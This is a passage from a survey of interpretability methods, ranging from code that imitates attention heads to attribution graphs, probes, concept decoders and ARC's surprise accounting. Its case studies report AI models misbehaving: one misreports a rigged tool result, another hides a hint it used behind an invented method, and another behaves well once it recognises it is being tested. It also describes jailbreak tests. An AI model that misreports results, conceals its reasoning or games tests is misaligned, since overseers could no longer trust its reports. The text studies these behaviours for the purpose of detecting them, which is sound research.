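Deletion is a fairer comparison, but still an easy one to beat. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over many texts, so that the weights no longer depended on the words. Doing this to half the heads in BERT and similar models caused little or no loss in performance. When they replaced every head in one model, its score for recognising names in text fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, compared with 0.57 when they zeroed the heads. Hayes and colleagues did not try average patterns,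 so some of their programs' advantage over deletion may come from putting weight in roughly the usual places rather than from anything the code identifies in the sentence. The better models in Hassid and colleagues' study lost more from the change, so newer models may depend more on attention patterns that vary with the words.

The question-answering results are weaker evidence for the programs than they first appear. Hayes and colleagues report that they could replace 30 to 40% of heads with programs without significant loss on six benchmarks, but deleting the same heads worked about as well until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark score also came from only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

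### Programs written for other heads

The best program for a head was usually one that Claude had written for a different head. This was true of 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. If a head's own program were no more likely to be the best than any other, we would expect about one head in each model to be matched with its own program. The actual number was about one of 704 heads in TinyLlama and about six of 144 in GPT-2.

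The programs written for TinyLlama's heads had an average overlap of only 28% with the heads they were written for. Claude therefore seems to have learned little about individual heads from their patterns, and most of the success came from trying a large library of guesses on every head. A chosen program can still be right if it was written for a different head, since heads with the same job ought to share a program. But the procedure works more like a search than like an expert reading a pattern and explaining it.

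More seriously, a program can score well by describing only what a head does most of the time. Suppose the currency head puts its weight on the first token except after a currency sign, which affects one token in 200. A program that always chose the first token would put 99.5% of the weight in the right place, for an overlap of 0.99, but would miss the only useful thing the head does. Replacing the head with this program would hardly raise perplexity on ordinary stories either. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many heads in their first-token group occasionally do something else. As with labels and examples, finding such exceptions requires text chosen to contain them, such as invoices.

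### Putting labels in a component's place

OpenAI's ablation scoring had already substituted ordinary-language descriptions of single neurons into a model's computations when Hayes and colleagues stated that this could not be done. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried it on a larger scale in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They replaced one feed-forward network in a small model with a stand-in of 32,768 features, only 32 of which were active at any token. Llama 3 8B then simulated the features from their labels, and the researchers fed its predictions back into the model.

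Even with the guesses adjusted to have a realistic overall distribution, the result was about as bad as setting the stand-in's whole output to zero. Most of the error came from features that Llama wrongly marked as active. It correctly ruled out only about 80% of the inactive features, and even at 99% it would have switched on more than 300 wrong ones at each token. Processing 10,000 texts also took 327 million separate guesses.

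The comparison with code is unfair, because the labels had to pick out 32 features from 32,768, while many of the programs mainly had to choose the first token. But it shows that explanations in words can also be tested by substitution. A program has the practical advantage of running directly, whereas a label needs a language model to interpret it, which is slow and adds errors.

### Human vocabulary inside code

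Like the function for the price unit, these programs can depend on human concepts. In their prompt, Hayes and colleagues suggested that Claude look for "syntactic patterns", such as weight on the main word of a phrase. Claude's functions could call spaCy and NLTK, two libraries that label words by part of speech or grammatical role. A function that links verbs to their subjects depends on the categories of human grammar as much as the label "links verbs to subjects" does. It may also rely on spaCy's tagger, a trained neural network, in which case the explanation itself contains an opaque model.

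People also use ordinary language to make sense of the library. The researchers had a language model sort the programs into six categories using their docstrings, the short notes that describe what a function is for. Substitution tests a program's code but not its docstrings or function names, so readers who rely on these can't be sure they match what the code does. *SoK* (2026), a study of language models that reconstruct source code from compiled software, warns of a similar problem. The models write readable code with natural names, but the code can subtly change what the original program did.

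Formal notation can produce strange descriptions when its vocabulary lacks a concept. One neuron in Mu and Andreas's study detected vertical rails, but their list of concepts didn't include rails, so the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Boggust and colleagues' structured labels have a related weakness. One feature that fires on names such as "Taylor Swift" was labeled as the field "musician", which wrongly implies that it would also fire on "guitarist".

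Code can sometimes avoid human concepts. A rule such as "read from the previous token" needs only positions. A program can also define a category by listing its members, whether or not the category has a name. Friedman and colleagues trained a program to find names of places and organisations in news stories, and it sorted words into its own numbered groups. One group included "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". The program was more likely to label a word as a place if the word before it was in this group. Friedman and colleagues describe the group as including prepositions, which is a helpful summary but doesn't account for "Saturday". The list is exact, but a reader who remembers it as "prepositions" is using an approximate label again.

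### When the program is too long to read

Friedman and colleagues also trained a transformer to sort short sequences and converted it into a Python program of about 300 lines. One of its rules checked for a 1 near the start of the answer and a 4 later on. They concede that such programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive", but a programmer can step through them with ordinary debugging tools.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) tested how much such inspection achieves, using a kind of check that a label could not support. One program counted how often each value occurred in a sequence and scored 100% on a sample of test inputs. An automatic search then found that it answered "six" for seven copies of the number 4. The cause was visible in the code. The program had counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because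 no training example had needed a seven. The researchers ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 permitted inputs and found 42 errors. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models made no errors on those inputs.

Lee and colleagues' programs for ranking values by frequency were each more than 2,000 lines long. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program answered 4, 4, 1. The researchers traced the mistake to a single step. The program correctly counted four 4s, then used that count to lower the second-place score for 3 by 8.6 points and the second-place score for 4 by only 1.4. They could explain individual errors like this one, but not the overall method either program used to rank values.

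An obvious remedy is to shorten the program, as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did for small, ordinarily trained transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first translate the whole network into a RASP-like program. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps can be made linear, but the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then remove as much of the program as they can while it still gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For a four-layer model that finds the most common character in a string, they cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. Those lines measure how common each character is and use the results as the scores for the answer. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three. The shortened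 program covers strings of different lengths, whereas a causal graph usually describes one kind of prompt.

The method worked mainly on models that could handle longer inputs than those they had trained on, and it failed on all the models that could not. Among the models that could, it succeeded for those trained on algorithmic tasks such as copying and sorting, and for 9 of the 14 trained on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by strict rules. Huang and colleagues think the models that could not handle longer inputs rely on a tangle of special cases for which no short program exists. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple program, because its training data are so varied, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

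If a faithful program can't be shortened, people can still trace single cases through it, as Lee and colleagues did, or summarise it in words and accept the errors this brings. A computer can also check the program against a formal statement of what it should do. But nobody has such a statement for most of what a language model does, and even small programs are slow to check. For one counting task, Lee and colleagues' solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs with a total length of seven tokens. At a length of eight, it had not finished after eight hours.

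## Causal graphs of how components act on each other

A label such as "prices", or a program that reproduces an attention head's pattern, leaves out what the rest of the network does with the component's output. People who oversee a model often need to know about causes, such as why it refused a request or what would change if they removed a part. A causal graph represents each cause as an arrow from one part to another, and researchers can check each arrow by intervening on the network.

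### Activation patching

The basic check is activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's output from one run of a model into another. For example, a capable model completes "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Researchers run a second prompt in which Juana gives the mango, so that the answer becomes "Kristi", and record one attention head's output at the last word. They then rerun the original sentence with that output in place of the head's own. If the model now favours "Kristi", the head carries information about who gave the mango. If the answer stays the same, either the head is irrelevant here or other components make up for the change.

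Repeating this for many components gives a circuit, a subset of the network that performs a task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists a published circuit of 18 attention heads in GPT-2 Small for sentences like this one. But someone first has to choose a task and a suitable pair of prompts.

### Building a graph for one prompt

An attribution graph traces the causes of one output on one prompt, and doesn't require a second prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, whose neurons each have too many meanings to label. The transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the feed-forward networks' outputs instead of rebuilding an activation. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output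 of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

In an 18-layer test model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

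With the attention patterns fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up:

effect of feature *s* on feature *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

Suppose a currency-sign feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to the price unit, and a number feature has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to the unit's input, so the currency-sign feature accounts for 60% of it.

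Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so the researchers keep only those that matter most for the output. They ignore the signs of the effects and rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these shares, the total influence of every node on every other is:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here *A* covers direct connections, *A*² covers two-step paths, and so on. For example, if "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas" and 0.1 of the input to "Austin", and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", then the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. Removing the least influential nodes usually makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

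The last step is to test the graph on the original model, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, as the graph predicted. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals. The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

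Some of these tests are weaker than they look because the researchers hold the layers they edit at the altered values, which guarantees that some of the effects on other features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, but these don't always match expectations. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku 3.5 the sum 36 + 59 and suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

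### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, their reported findings cover only a small part of what the model did. A trained reader usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models but did not remove the need for this work.

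Error nodes account for part of the gap. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and 39% to error nodes. The explained share was 80% on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for explaining each important node's immediate inputs. When a prompt used scrambled letters to request malware, almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see that the model refused but could not trace what triggered the refusal.

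Fixing the attention patterns creates another gap, because the graph then shows what information the model moved between words but not why. Haiku 3.5 correctly answered "(B)" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it identified that option. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" feature.

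A graph for one prompt may not apply to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku 3.5 completes with "during", and found no feature active for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues caution that if their method finds nothing wrong with a model, this is only slight evidence that the model is safe.

### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic used an attribution graph in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported a tool's output when it was surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to use a code tool on an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

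This looks like a lie, and the first internal evidence also suggested it was one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that an initial analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred from NLA explanations that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer instead of the tool's. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy rather than carrying out a plan to deceive.

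The attribution graph traced where the number came from. In simplified form:

```
user's question  --(+)-->  "ends in 91"  --(stronger +)-->  answer "491"
tool's output    --(+)-->  "ends in 92"  --(weaker +)-->    answer "492"
```

The "ends in 91" feature was active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its report, its own number and the tool's both influenced the answer, but its own had more influence. The graph therefore supported the verbal account and refined it by showing that the model had not simply ignored the tool's result. The graph also connected the question to the answer. An NLA describes one activation at a time, so a reader who finds 491 in the explanations at both the question and the answer has to infer that one led to the other.

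Anthropic's two accounts differ on what the graph contributed. In the system card, the graph reveals the more benign explanation, while in the later paper it confirms what the NLA explanations had already suggested. Neither account describes the obvious experiment of suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model then reports 492. Neither establishes why the model reported its own answer instead, which an engineer would want to know before trying to fix the behaviour.

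Features for deception became active after the model had given its answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive but afterwards recognised its report as misleading.

### Words at the nodes

"Ends in 91" is a short label like those examined in earlier sections. Without such labels, the graph would show only that one numbered feature had outweighed another. The arrows can also be put into words, as in the account above. A graph adds relations between the labeled features and gives each relation a strength that an experiment can contradict.

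Any mistake in a label therefore carries over into the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found their own labels more reliable than automatic ones, but they still made many mistakes with the arithmetic features when they relied on example texts. They thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, such as 7 + 8, when it actually responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct such errors because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no such complete list exists for the kinds of refusal.

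Labels in older circuits have the same weakness. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with perfect labels, more than one graph may fit a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR (whether two inputs differ), which can be built from simpler operations in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for each of the two unequal combinations separately.

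The researchers ran every possible subnetwork separately and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each one could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in 536 ways. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like each step. Both algorithms passed every intervention test, in 159 arrangements for the two algorithms combined. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

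XOR may be too simple a task to rule out many explanations, since it has only four combinations of inputs. Networks that learned several logical operations at once did have fewer valid explanations, at least up to four operations. But the problem remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

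One pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. That is enough for an engineer who wants to stop a chatbot from inventing fees, because any circuit that correctly predicts the effect of an edit will do. It is less satisfactory for an auditor who wants to know whether a model intended to deceive, since two circuits that predict the same answers could support different conclusions about its intent.

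Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem. Their builders don't look for a subnetwork that works by itself, and once they have chosen the features, arithmetic determines every arrow. But different features give different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared two transcoders on a prompt that asks what is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a process in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other, which makes it less faithful if the original model also works that way.

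### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables such that intervening on the activations has effects that match those of intervening on the corresponding variables. For the sentence about the mango, the algorithm might record which of the two friends is giving in one variable, then output the other friend's name.

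To test this, researchers train a mapping φ that translates an activation *h* into new coordinates and reserve some of these for the variable. They run a second prompt with a different giver, copy its values for the reserved coordinates and translate the result back:

h → φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the reserved coordinates taken from the second prompt)

The network then finishes its computation. The score is the share of cases in which its answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same change. This is activation patching applied to whatever φ selects instead of to a whole component.

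*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, such as that each layer preserves all the information about the input. The mapping can use that information to select whichever activation will lead to the required answer, so the mapping itself performs the algorithm's computation. In experiments on language models, a flexible mapping achieved a perfect score even when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

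The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which are too simple to compute much themselves. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the scores of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. This is encouraging, but the researchers could not give a formal reason to trust linear mappings, which also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Linear mappings will miss any information that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

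More recent work shows that linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features* (2026), simple rotations were too inflexible for some tasks, but more flexible linear mappings could link unrelated features into a false causal path. One such mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is, which an engineer would need to know to edit it.

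A more practical safeguard is to test a mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. Such a test would have shown that the perfect scores were largely a product of training, so researchers have reason to distrust any causal claim they have checked only on the kind of prompts that produced it.

This objection applies less to attribution graphs, because researchers do not start with an algorithm and train a mapping to fit it. But they do train a transcoder to imitate the model, and the transcoder could produce the right outputs by a different method. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features in both the original model and the version the graph describes. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction).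 The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long chain of arrows is less trustworthy than a short one.

### Models trained to have small graphs

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to explain. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forced most of a model's weights to zero during training. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each part of the model can affect only a few others. The researchers then removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed a given simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well.

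They also deleted the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, which severely damaged performance on the task. This partly answers the objection from Méloux and colleagues, because a separate second circuit for the same task should have taken over. The test can't rule out alternative circuits that share parts with the deleted one, or several interpretations of the same circuit.

A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of a dense model used for comparison. A circuit describes what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may contribute differently to other tasks. An explanation of the weight itself could apply to all of them.

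These results concern models built for the purpose, while auditors have to examine the dense models that people use. OpenAI's researchers tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with an existing dense one. Linear maps, called bridges, convert activations between the models so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers can still predict text well. The sparse model could then provide a readable graph of what the dense model does. But good predictions from the mixture do not prove that both models use the same method, so researchers would still have to test the graph's arrows by intervening in the dense model.

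## Predictors that no one needs to read

A trained reader spends an hour or two studying an attribution graph, often only to predict whether the model will refuse, lie or invent a fee on the next input. If explanations matter because they let people predict behaviour, an accurate predictor serves that purpose without anyone having to understand how it works. The predictor could be a short formula, a second neural network or the model itself, trained to predict its own behaviour.

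On this view, making a predictor readable can only make its predictions worse. Labels leave out exceptions, NLAs have to fit an activation into 500 tokens, and researchers prune causal graphs until a person can understand them. A predictor that no one needs to read can use everything in an activation, including patterns that match no human concept. Researchers who use counterfactual simulatability already judge explanations by the predictions they allow, so they could train for the predictions directly and skip the explanation.

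### Linear probes

The simplest predictor is a linear probe. Researchers record a model's activations on examples that have some property and examples that lack it, such as dishonest and honest answers. They then find the weights *w* and offset *b* that best separate the two groups:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is an activation and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations each contain 4,096 numbers, a probe takes about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself takes billions. Probes therefore use little enough computation to run on every token a deployed model processes. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives effective monitoring with probes, using little computation, as one example of what interpretability researchers can contribute.

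Probes still depend on human concepts, because someone has to decide which training examples count as dishonest. Each probe also detects only one property. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model has no examples to train a probe on.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

A Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD) is a predictor that can take any question. Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research group, built one for Llama 3.1 8B in 2025. Its encoder compares each activation from a middle layer with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 with the highest scores:

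active concepts = the 16 largest entries of W·h + b

The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives the active concepts for each token and a question in ordinary language, and writes an answer. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to pass on information that is useful for many questions. The decoder never receives the original activations, so the concepts are its only source of information about them.

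Most of the training needs no labelled data. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive segments of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder has to predict the third:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | third segment so far, active concepts)

The researchers train the encoder and decoder together in this stage. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as whether the user is married.

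The aim is to predict Llama's behaviour, but the first stage trains the decoder to predict the text that actually came next, not what Llama would have written. This stage therefore rewards finding anything in the activations that helps to predict the text, whether or not Llama uses it. Training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions instead gave slightly worse results. The second stage is closer to the aim, because the researchers kept only conversations in which Llama's answers to several questions fitted the same assumption.

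### Jailbreaks, secret hints and implanted concepts

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues combined three known tricks with 50 harmful requests and gave the decoder Llama's activations on each prompt, but not its reply. They then asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the trick was to hide the request in a story about a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful act 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama, scored below 30%. But the prompts mention the harmful act, so the decoder could succeed just by recovering the prompt's topic.

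In the second test, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers it couldn't give unaided, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer as a hint, which they called a "top-secret shortcut". Llama gave the right answer. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to describe a clever, made-up mathematical method. Decoders that read its activations revealed the hint much more often. But the activations came from the user's message, which contained the hint, so a decoder only had to detect that a hint was present.

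The third test avoids this problem. The researchers took 58 concepts, such as oceans and denim, and added a direction for one of them to Llama's activations while it processed the message "Hi." The decoder named the implanted concept, or something directly relevant, much more often than Llama did. The message contained no clues to the concept, and the decoder had not been trained on altered activations. This is the best evidence that a PCD reads activations instead of guessing from the surrounding text.

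The experiments also test whether limiting the decoder to readable concepts hurts its performance. After training, the researchers could bypass the concepts and give the decoder the full activations. This more than tripled the success rate on the most complicated jailbreak and gave the best results on secret hints, but it reduced accuracy on questions about users after enough training. Even with the concepts bypassed, the PCD did better on jailbreaks than LatentQA, a decoder with the same design and training data that was never restricted to a short list of concepts. Using the list during training seems to have helped the decoder learn to read activations better.

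More training generally improved results on all three tests, up to the 72 million tokens used for the main version. The concepts also became easier to label, but this levelled off at around 100 million tokens. Beyond 36 million tokens, an ordinary SAE with 50 active features had more interpretable features than the PCD. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on a model's outputs may be too easy compared with rebuilding its activations, and so provide a weaker signal.

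### Using the concepts to check an answer

A PCD still comes with some explanation in words, because Huang and colleagues automatically labeled each concept. People can use these labels to check a surprising answer. Llama usually explained its refusals of harmful requests by citing the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the most active concepts included one whose label mentions "legal or formal contexts". The researchers treat this as independent evidence that legal concerns are present in the activations.

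The concept's activity is weak evidence that Llama refused because of legal concerns, since the concept's label also covers full stops and references to future events. The concept might be just as active on harmless requests that end in a full stop. Even if Llama does represent legal concerns, they may not have caused the refusal.

A second case is more convincing because an intervention supports the decoder's answer. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90% of the time, and earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error.

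The labels can also be less informative than the decoder. In one example, the decoder had to determine whether Llama assumed a user was male. The relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader can see the connection after learning the answer, but would have struggled to predict the answer from the labels.

### Three visions of interpretability

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the PCD's developers, wants researchers to train assistants end to end, meaning directly on the tasks for which people need interpretability. Huang and colleagues point out that a computer can check the outcomes of many such tasks. For example, an assistant could receive a description of a behaviour and choose neurons to delete. Training would reward it for stopping that behaviour and penalise it for disturbing other behaviours. Huang and colleagues argue that a successful assistant must have learned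 something true about the model's internal structure, and that it can keep improving with more computing power.

This argument holds even if the units of explanation are not the network's real components. The PCD's concepts are useful because they help the decoder, which is a very rough stand-in for a person. If a person took its place, training would favour concepts that people could use. But success at a task doesn't show what an assistant has learned. A decoder that recognises a jailbreak may have learned how Llama stores the topic of a prompt and nothing about why the jailbreak works.

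Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes a more pragmatic view. They recommend choosing a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, finding a measurable task that tracks progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Subtracting it made the tests informative again, though the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

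In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal opinion piece, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test yields little information and may mislead, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on future models, which may be very different from today's. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest current measures.

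One commenter on Gao's post objects that a person can't keep all the detail of an AI system in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. This is a good objection to full human understanding, but a machine might be able to handle the detail. Steinhardt hopes a trained assistant will do so and answer people's questions. Nanda's team would accept a predictor that no one can read if it passed a well-chosen test, whereas Gao would want to know why it passed.

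### Explanations written for an algorithm

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research organisation, wants a complete explanation but does not expect people to read it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explanation in a formal language that could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would use this explanation to calculate a property of the network's behaviour, such as how often the network causes a catastrophe.

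The obvious alternative is to run the network on random inputs and count, but this fails for very rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which is true for one input in a million. If the explanation shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding one such case by chance would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about 3 million. Multiplying them is valid only if the conditions are independent. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product.

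A proof would remove this risk. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer on an algorithmic task and proved several lower limits on its accuracy. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* summarises the results. Checking every input gave the exact accuracy but made the proof very long. The shortest proof showed only that the accuracy was at least 0%. Proofs that used knowledge of the network's mechanism fell between these two in length and strength, and were shorter than other proofs of an equally strong guarantee. Proof length therefore measures understanding in a way that doesn't depend on anyone finding the explanation clear.

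ARC considers such proofs unworkable for large networks, because they must allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction between parts, even those that don't matter. It proposes *heuristic* explanations instead, which assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1/10 is the sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern. On the transformer from the 2024 study, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were. But unlike those limits, the estimates can be higher than the true accuracy.

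### Surprise accounting

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by adding up two kinds of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts the facts about the network that the explanation has to specify. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given those facts. Both are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

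ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and the circuit outputs "true" for all of them. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise.

Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, so each "true" now carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. The remaining surprise is 256 × 0.415 ≈ 106 bits.

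The full explanation is that the circuit has two halves, and the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half. One half therefore always outputs "true", so the final OR does too. Specifying this explanation takes 15 bits for the pattern of NOT gates, 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates, and 1 for the final gate.

| Explanation | Bits to specify it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
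| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| …and the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| …and so do the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row is hardly better than the second, because the pattern of NOT gates explains little until someone finds the rest. The total penalises both a short label that leaves most of the behaviour unexplained and a long program that just lists cases. A list is still a good explanation if no other explanation has a lower total, which may happen when a network has memorised facts.

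ARC regards an explanation as complete when its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into training the network. It has produced complete explanations only for tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) explains a 10-parameter network that finds the smaller of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation takes about 40 bits, including 22 for checking that two pairs of numbers are almost equal. The researchers could not fully explain a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. They partly explained 5 of its 16 neurons and used what they learned to build a more accurate network by hand, but they could not estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

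### Estimates that compete with sampling

ARC now calls its estimates "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. A researcher at ARC says the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an explanation predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic algorithm would include those 100 results in its average but keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs until the explanation gave a reason to change it. This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but it makes more sense for one that might behave well whenever it detects a test.

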